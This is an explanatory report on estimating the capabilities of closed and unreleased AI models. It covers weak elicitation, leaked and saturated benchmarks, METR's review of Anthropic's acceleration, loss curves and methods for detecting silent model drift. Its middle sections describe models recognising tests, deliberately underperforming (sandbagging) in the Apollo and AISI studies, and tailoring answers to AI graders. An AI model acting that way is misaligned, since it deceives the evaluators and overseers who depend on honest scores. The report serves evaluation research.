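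Weak elicitation often leaves signs an outsider can see. The transcripts may contain refusals, answers in the wrong format, or commands that failed because a tool was missing. The score may also still be rising when the token budget runs out. If a model solves 40% of tasks with one million tokens, 50% with two million and 60% with four million, nothing suggests 60% is its limit. The evaluator should keep doubling the budget until the score levels off, or report "at least 60% with four million tokens".

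Cost is often the first limit on testing. Fable 5 cost over $31 per task on AA-Briefcase, so running 100 such tasks 50 times each would cost about $155,000. An evaluator may therefore have to reserve repeated attempts for the tasks where a rare success would matter most.

### Leaked and saturated tests

A score is too high when the model saw the questions in training. Suppose 30% of a test's questions leaked, and the model answers all of those correctly but only half of the others. It will score 65%, but it would score only 50% on new questions.

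Developers rarely disclose how much their training data overlaps with test questions, so outsiders check whether accuracy drops on new questions of equal difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular public test. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, and some model families did consistently worse on the new problems, but the strongest models showed little drop. An evaluator who can't afford that many new questions can change the names and numbers in the old ones, though this detects only the crudest memorisation.

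Keeping test questions private is a stronger defence. Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over several versions in 2026. But a private test is safe only until someone sends its questions to the developer's API, so evaluators also depend on the developer's promises about what it stores and trains on.

Saturation causes the opposite problem by hiding improvements. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so a much better model could gain only 2.4 points. On a curve with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 97.6% to 99% would take about 4 index points. Wrong answers in the answer key can leave even less room for improvement. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

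When a test is saturated, several models score near the top and often miss the same questions. The remedy is to replace it with a harder test, but that can change the ranking. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, covers three versions of Artificial Analysis's index published within about a week.

| Version | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
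| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and added new evaluations. Version 4.3 added tests of command-line work and office automation, two of Astra's strengths. A five-point lead disappeared because the tests changed. Anyone comparing scores from different weeks would have mistaken the effect of these changes for a sharp drop in both models' abilities.

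### Models that recognise a test

Test prompts often look artificial, with tidy instructions, invented companies and an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Across pairs of one test and one real example, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

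A model may recognise a test without changing how it responds. Recognition matters most for tests of behaviour, where a model might follow a rule only because it detects that it is being checked. It can also make a capability score too high or too low, since a model may put more or less effort into a test than into ordinary use.

Some models write in their reasoning that the situation looks like a test, but many closed services show customers only a summary of it. An evaluator who sees only the summary can give the model two versions of the same task, one obviously artificial and one built from real files and correspondence, and compare the results. A difference shows that presentation affects the results. Equal results are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

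A model can also score too high because its answers suit the grader. Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, automatic grading could overrate the model, and hand grading would give it a lower score, as Epoch AI's did. This is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the 17-point difference. An evaluator can check by having people regrade a random sample of the answers that the automatic grader accepted.

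### Underperforming on purpose

Models can deliberately score below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging, when they have a reason to. Apollo Research demonstrated this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) by giving models multiplication problems along with documents describing the consequences of a good score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34% when the documents said that scoring above 50% on arithmetic would lead the developers to remove its mathematical ability, and 99% when they gave it a reason to do well.

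This result shows that a model could deliberately score low under contrived conditions, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests. The size of the effect is still alarming for an outsider, because 34% looks like the true score of a weaker model.

A model that deliberately underperforms can leave traces if it does so clumsily. It may fail easy questions while solving harder ones of the same kind, or score worse than chance. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gives ten or fewer right answers well under once in a thousand attempts. A model at 150 on the index should score about 72% on ARC-AGI, so a score of 35% would also call for an explanation, although specialisation or a broken scaffold would be more likely than deceit.

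Underperformance is much harder to detect when a model does it carefully. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had one team train five models, some of which hid their ability under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify those models. Methods that relied only on outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Better prompts did not reliably recover the hidden ability, but further training did, sometimes with a single correct demonstration. This training also improved some of the models that were not hiding ability, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

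An evaluator with an ordinary API account can offer the model worked examples, and can change only the stated consequences of a good score to see whether the score changes. Training the model is a stronger test, but the developer must offer training as a service or grant access beyond the API. An evaluator who can't train the model should report a low score on a dangerous capability as the best performance anyone obtained, and list the prompts, tools, number of attempts and budget used.

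## Estimating models that outsiders cannot query

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's customers could not use its API to query three models that METR knew only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic had not released any of them when METR published its findings on 5 November.

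METR saw the test scores of models that outsiders cannot query, but most outsiders have to estimate these models from the trend in released ones, the usual delay before release, leaks, spending, and what the company and its staff choose to publish.

### The trend and the delay

The simplest method assumes that the best internal model follows the same trend as released models but is a few months ahead. Epoch AI's trend is a nearly straight line that rises 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, so extending their trend would soon have produced estimates that were far too low.

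The 14-point line has been more accurate, but its estimate was still too low. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and adding 14 points a year for 26 months gives about 167. Fable 5.2, the best released model in November 2026, scored 174. The line was off by half a year of progress at the old rate, even for a model that customers could use.

An outsider can estimate how far the internal model is ahead of the released one by multiplying the release delay by the rate of progress. At 14 points a year, a three-month delay puts the internal model 3.5 points ahead, or 7 points if the pace has doubled. The delay varies a lot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic had held Model 2 for at least three months by the time of METR's report.

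An unreleased model may also be almost the same as a released one. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's graph as two public models, and took them to be variants of those models. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the graph's recent rate of 29 points a year.

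### Leaks about models that never came out

In 2024 Anthropic promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus for later that year, then removed the promise from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected the conflicting reports. Bloomberg wrote that the model was behind schedule, in a story about disappointing training runs at several companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, wrote that the model had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

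The SemiAnalysis account made commercial sense. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model if it could train a small one to do most of the same things. But in January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that any larger model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic never released 3.5 Opus, so outsiders still can't check how good it was.

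A leak about OpenAI from the same weeks proved more accurate. The Information reported that a model called Orion improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its pretraining loss, published in November 2026, fits the report. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only about 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

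### Staff polls and company statements

Staff opinions of internal models can be weak evidence, even though staff use the models every day. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, people using the strongest internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

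People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at estimating the effect. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and also objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

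Official statements are more careful, though they can still mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report was less definite, giving a central estimate just under two and adding that the speedup might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. An outsider who read only the public statement might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5.

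METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Securities law punishes companies for making false statements to investors, which makes their filings more reliable than interviews but also gives them a reason to disclose less. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warned investors that Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Outsiders therefore could not infer from the call that Anthropic's next models would come late.

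Zvi also used the law to predict that Anthropic probably couldn't release its pretraining losses until 14 December, when a restricted period after the listing ended, but Kaplan published them on the 4th.

### Spending

Spending is easier to observe than an internal model, but compute is only one of the things that determine capability. For example, Epoch AI inferred that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors and short of time, made GPT-5 by putting more post-training into a smaller model than GPT-4.5, using less compute in total. Many people had expected GPT-5 to be the larger model. OpenAI's loss curve supports the inference about size, since even the later GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, while GPT-4.5's was clearly lower.

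METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026. Even an outsider who knew everything about the company's training runs would therefore have had no reason to predict it. Real outsiders knew less, and judging by Anthropic's December disclosure, many had also overestimated the compute.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment is the best available test of these methods because it compared what outsiders could see with what Anthropic knew. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

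Anthropic showed METR its benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal surveys and forecasts and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

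METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index, the AECI, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

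That interval covers only statistical noise. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores understate its early progress. For example, if scores rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 after, the ratio is 1.9, but it drops to 1.45 if the true early rate was 20. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

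METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly used as an assistant to human researchers, but called this figure very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, by dprkay's count. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it got more data.

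METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Zvi explains that the public version largely presents the evidence METR was free to discuss. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. One Anthropic researcher's favourite explanation for the data appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster, and accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

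### Why the public models looked ordinary

In spring 2026, a careful outsider could examine Anthropic's released models and find no acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined METR's time horizons and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but within the margin of error. At an 80% success rate, it was on the trend or slightly below.

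Anthropic had fitted a line rising about 13.6 AECI points a year to its best earlier models. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, but Opus 4.7, which came later, scored only 1 point above it. The natural reading was that Anthropic had built one unusually good model, perhaps by making it larger, and that its ordinary progress continued.

A single jump in scores and a faster pace are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose scores rose 15 points a year until the jump. The table shows how much further they would rise afterwards if that pace continued, and if it doubled.

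| Months after the jump | Old pace | Doubled pace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini is about five points wide, so a difference of 2.5 points after two months could easily be noise. After six months, the difference would be fairly clear. The unreleased models mattered because they extended the record further past the jump than the public models did.

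Fitting one straight line through a jump also gives a misleading slope. If scores rise at 15 points a year and jump once by 6, they end the year 21 points higher. A line between the endpoints would make progress look 1.4 times as fast, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump. For this reason, the estimate of 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for the model Haiku 5.5 did not settle whether progress had sped up. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, and Zvi argues that they also ruled out the possibility that a single jump was the only change.

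They did not rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay's trend lines for METR's data fit well with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks later. dprkay thinks the pace may have doubled only recently and been about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. The public data include too few models, with error bars too wide, to distinguish between these possibilities.

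Opus models alone give a steeper line, at nearly 35 points a year. They may have been catching up by learning from Mythos. If so, their progress would have to slow once they got close. Released models can therefore improve faster for a while than the hidden models that help train them.

### What people had expected

Before the assessment, METR's team had not expected much acceleration. METR explains why in the opening of its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* translates into German. Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and past progress depended on growing compute, so a large speed-up would require a remarkable increase in something else. Most project staff changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, though some disagreement remained.

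Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. His range isn't directly comparable with METR's figure of two, because it probably refers to the effect of AI alone, while METR's figure includes hiring and everything else. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it raises the pace from 1 to about 1.8. By METR's central estimate, AI therefore added about 80% to the pace, compared with the 15% to 30% Greenblatt expected.

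Greenblatt may still have been right. At the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 with the same 80% share due to AI gives 1.24 from AI, which is within his range. But the baselines may differ. METR compared October 2026 with a period when Anthropic's staff already used AI to write code. If Greenblatt was comparing with no AI at all, his estimate should have been higher than METR's, and he missed by more than these figures suggest.

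Estimates of productivity need a further conversion to show how fast progress would be. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Even a real fourfold gain would not make progress four times as fast, because experiments still need compute. In Tadepalli's model, progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55, which gives the following results if compute stays the same.

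| Claim | Increase in labour | Resulting pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12× | 3.9× |
| Anthropic staff with Mythos 5 | 6× | 2.7× |
| The gain Redwood Research doubted | 4× | 2.1× |
| Needed for METR's estimate of AI's effect | 2.9× | 1.8× |

METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Redwood Research's doubts about a fourfold gain. It is much harder to reconcile with the staff's twelvefold figure, unless the gains came mostly in work that hardly affects progress.

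### What the loss curves add

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published gave outsiders internal measurements of models they could not use. On OpenAI's text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Loss then stayed almost flat until GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another.

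With natural logarithms, these losses mean that the probability a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76. Nobody could have predicted from those percentages that the last increase would bring new mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

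Capability rose a great deal during the flat years, as the losses and index scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show. GPT-4.5 scored 10 index points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. The loss of o3 was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, so at the same rate it should have gained less than 1 point, but it scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. IT之家 lists Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet at nearly the same loss, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

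An outsider who knows an internal model's loss therefore can't determine its capability without also knowing how much reinforcement learning followed. Equal drops in loss may also differ in importance. Some text is unpredictable for any model, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible. If it were 0.6, a drop of 0.034 from GPT-4's level would remove 11% of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.76, the same drop would remove 21%.

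The heights of the two curves don't show which company is ahead, partly because the companies use different test texts and partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 300-byte passage equally well, and the values of −log *p* for its tokens add up to 90 for each model. If one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 90, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference, giving both models about 0.43 bits per byte, but they would still need to be tested on the same text.

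Tokenizers may also affect OpenAI's own curve. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, a bigger change than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Microsoft has published a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Outsiders can compare the two figures because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, and OpenAI let it use the same test text. OpenAI's models might have a small advantage on code written in their own company's style.

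Pachocki attributes most of the steep fall in OpenAI's curve in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. If he is right, the fall is weaker evidence than it might appear that AI is speeding up research there as well. METR's 80% applies to a different company and to capability after all training, so it and Pachocki's explanation could both be correct.

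### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on the capability index, behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people often treat this gap as an estimate of how far China is behind the United States in AI.

The open models are 8 points and four months behind the frontier. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take seven months. Gaining them in four months takes a rate of 24 points a year. This can happen when the frontier is accelerating, or when it moves in large jumps and the open models have just missed one. "Four months behind" sounds closer than "8 points behind", which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

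Both figures compare released models. To compare the best models that exist, an analyst has to correct for how long each side keeps its models before release:

actual lag = lag between released models + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

Here are some examples with the four-month lag and invented delays.

| Closed developer's delay | Open developer's delay | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|
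| None | None | 4 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 2 months |

Correcting for unreleased models can make the estimated lag longer or shorter, because a Chinese company may also have a stronger model that it has not released. Discussions of hidden American models often leave this out. The lag between released models is still the right figure for someone who wants to know what a criminal can download today. A government that wants to know what a rival state's best laboratory can do needs the actual lag, so it has to estimate how long companies in each country wait before releasing their models.

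If American companies start holding models back for longer, the lag between released models will shrink even if Chinese developers have gained no ground. Suppose the American companies' delay grows from three months to six while both sides keep improving at the same pace. The lag between released models would fall from four months to one, but the actual lag would stay the same.

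## Keeping an estimate current when the model changes

An estimate of a closed model can go out of date in three ways. The company can change the service but keep the service's name, which is called drift. Users can find better prompts or tools for a model that hasn't changed, so an old score understates what it can do. And a successor, which may already be running inside the company, can suddenly make a statement about "the best model" false.

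### What counts as the same model

People use a name like ChatGPT for several things. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much research on these systems assumes some way of telling models apart but has no framework for doing so. They propose four levels of analysis, partly by analogy with software. In ordinary speech, "the same program" can mean the same product, the same release or the same copy on one computer.

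Someone estimating a closed model has to choose between names that cover more or less.

| Kind of name | Example | What can change under it |
|---|---|---|
| Product family | GPT-5 | Almost everything |
| Alias | deepseek-chat | The version it points to |
| Dated version | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Hardware, settings and filters around the model |

The alias deepseek-chat pointed to a series of different models, with ten documented releases in 19 months. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published which version each alias currently pointed to. Seven also ran a chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

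None of the nine companies let outsiders confirm that the model they were using was the one in the company's published safety tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" without naming the dated version. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version, though some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal versions.

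Testing a chatbot through the API can also give misleading results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. GPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. When they retested the API name gpt-5-chat-latest two months later, the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed.

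### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In summer 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a paper seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the original paper's 500 test numbers were all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. The March version listed the divisors it needed to check but skipped the divisions. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed,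 but that the original paper contained no evidence of lost capability.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in the final version, which made the drop much smaller.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4, primes and composites (final version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, primes and composites (final version) | 49.6% | 76.2% |

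Someone could score about 84% by calling every number prime unless its last digit ruled that out. The new composites were random numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so this simple rule would get all the primes and about 67% of the composites right. If the March version again recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed the last-digit clue by leaving out numbers with a factor below 30. GPT-4 may not have used the rule, but we can't tell from the score whether it did anything cleverer.

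The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time (the paper's figure of 99.7% is an addition error). Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it had stopped writing out its reasoning, even when prompted to.

The final paper's other mathematics task supports the same explanation. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a range, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced with the sum of their squared digits. When the prompt asked for reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. When it did not, accuracy was 27% in March and 32% in June. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped following the instruction to reason, which had produced the good answers.

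Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their October 2023 summary, *Is ChatGPT is getting worse over time?*, that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability out. That was little help to a company whose product relied on the old prompts. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

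The study compared two versions with different dates, and customers could still request the March version by name. It is therefore good evidence that an update can change behaviour sharply, but not that OpenAI secretly altered a dated version.

### How many questions a retest needs

The simplest way to look for drift is to ask the same questions again. To detect a change in accuracy from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the analyst needs about

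*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions before and the same number after. The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. A fall from 84% to 51% takes only about 28 questions each time. A fall from 84% to 80% takes about 1,440.

The formula assumes that each test uses different questions. A test that repeats the same questions needs fewer of them, as does a comparison of two models on the same tasks. If 6% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by four points, but about 390 questions are enough to detect the fall.

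Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, therefore recommends also measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often an unchanged model answers the same request differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) reports that in the 2023 study, the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. If 7% of answers change after an update, the difference might therefore be only this ordinary variation.

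Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan), recommends calibrating a drift test like a laboratory scale. The analyst first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then runs the test on models altered by known amounts to learn how small a change it can detect. A report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed.

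Frequent testing creates false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an analyst who tests an unchanged model every week has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this on simulated streams of results in which nothing had changed. A common method, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new result, raised false alarms on 67% of the streams from one dataset and 75% from another.

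One remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the 52 weekly tests, but detecting the four-point drop then takes nearly 3,200 questions per test instead of 1,440. Another is to use a test that stays valid however often the analyst checks the results. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses one based on an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and grows when results look unlike the old ones. If nothing has changed, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for as long as the monitoring lasts.

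If another AI model does the grading, that model can change too. An analyst can check for this by keeping the original answers and having them graded again, since the grader has changed if the marks differ.

### Comparing answers instead of scores

A model can change while its accuracy stays the same, so researchers have developed tests that compare the wording of its answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten answers to each prompt in a set from both the old and the new service, then count the positions at which two answers contain the same token. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one. They shuffle the old and new answers together many times to find how large a difference in resemblance chance alone can produce.

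In simulations with open models, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as storing the parameters less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each, and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by the parameters Meta had released. With a closed model, the analyst has to compare its answers with ones saved earlier.

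Comparing output probabilities is a cheaper way to detect small changes in a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, so they average several requests before comparing. The method could detect training on a single extra example. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned probabilities.

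In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, some of the same researchers get similar sensitivity from the answers alone (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, as low as possible. At a temperature of 0.01, raising one token's score by 0.02 moves its chance of being chosen from 50% to 88%, compared with 50.5% at the usual temperature of 1.

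They check five such prompts, running each three times. On a prompt with a fifty-fifty split, all three runs give the same word by chance a quarter of the time. This would happen on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

The table compares the methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

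| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing whole answers (Gao and colleagues) | 0.67 | $146 |
| Output probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied tokens | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a separate test with more models, so small differences between it and the others mean little.

Both teams also monitored commercial services. Over more than four months, the probability method flagged 37 suspected changes among 189 services, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two companies replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it made changes regularly. The method found no changes in 19 OpenAI services over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with each service changing as often as once every 2.3 years.

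The tied-token method flagged changes in 8 of 53 inexpensive services in 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirmed that one of these changes was real, because the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The method requires access to the first words a model produces, so it fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, as happens with many of the strongest closed models.

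A company that wanted to hide a model change could recognise a one-letter prompt and keep the answer to it constant. The researchers think this would be risky, because other prompts could expose the inconsistency.

### What an alarm means

These tests can detect changes that don't matter to the estimate. For example, new hardware can shift a model's probabilities slightly without changing its exam results. *AgentProv* (2026) compared three detection methods on nine services that offered open models. The method of Gao and colleagues accepted only one service as genuine. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which needs a local copy of the model, accepted two. A test of which tools the model chose to use accepted seven. Nobody knew how the companies had set the services up, so the comparison can't show which method was right. All three may have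 been right, because a model can word its answers differently and still choose the same tools.

Tests that identify a model can distinguish one company's model from another's, but according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), they usually miss a change in how a company runs the same dated version. They are still useful to anyone who buys access through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), 11 of 24 resellers' services failed an identity check. One of them sold a "GPT-4o-mini" that behaved more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

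A retest can also miss a change because of the model's settings. Jerry Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. Without reasoning, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Many services let customers shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so an evaluator who tests only the default setting could miss drift that some customers experience.

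### Claude in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating in late August and found three faults in the systems that run the model.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the model discard the most likely next token.

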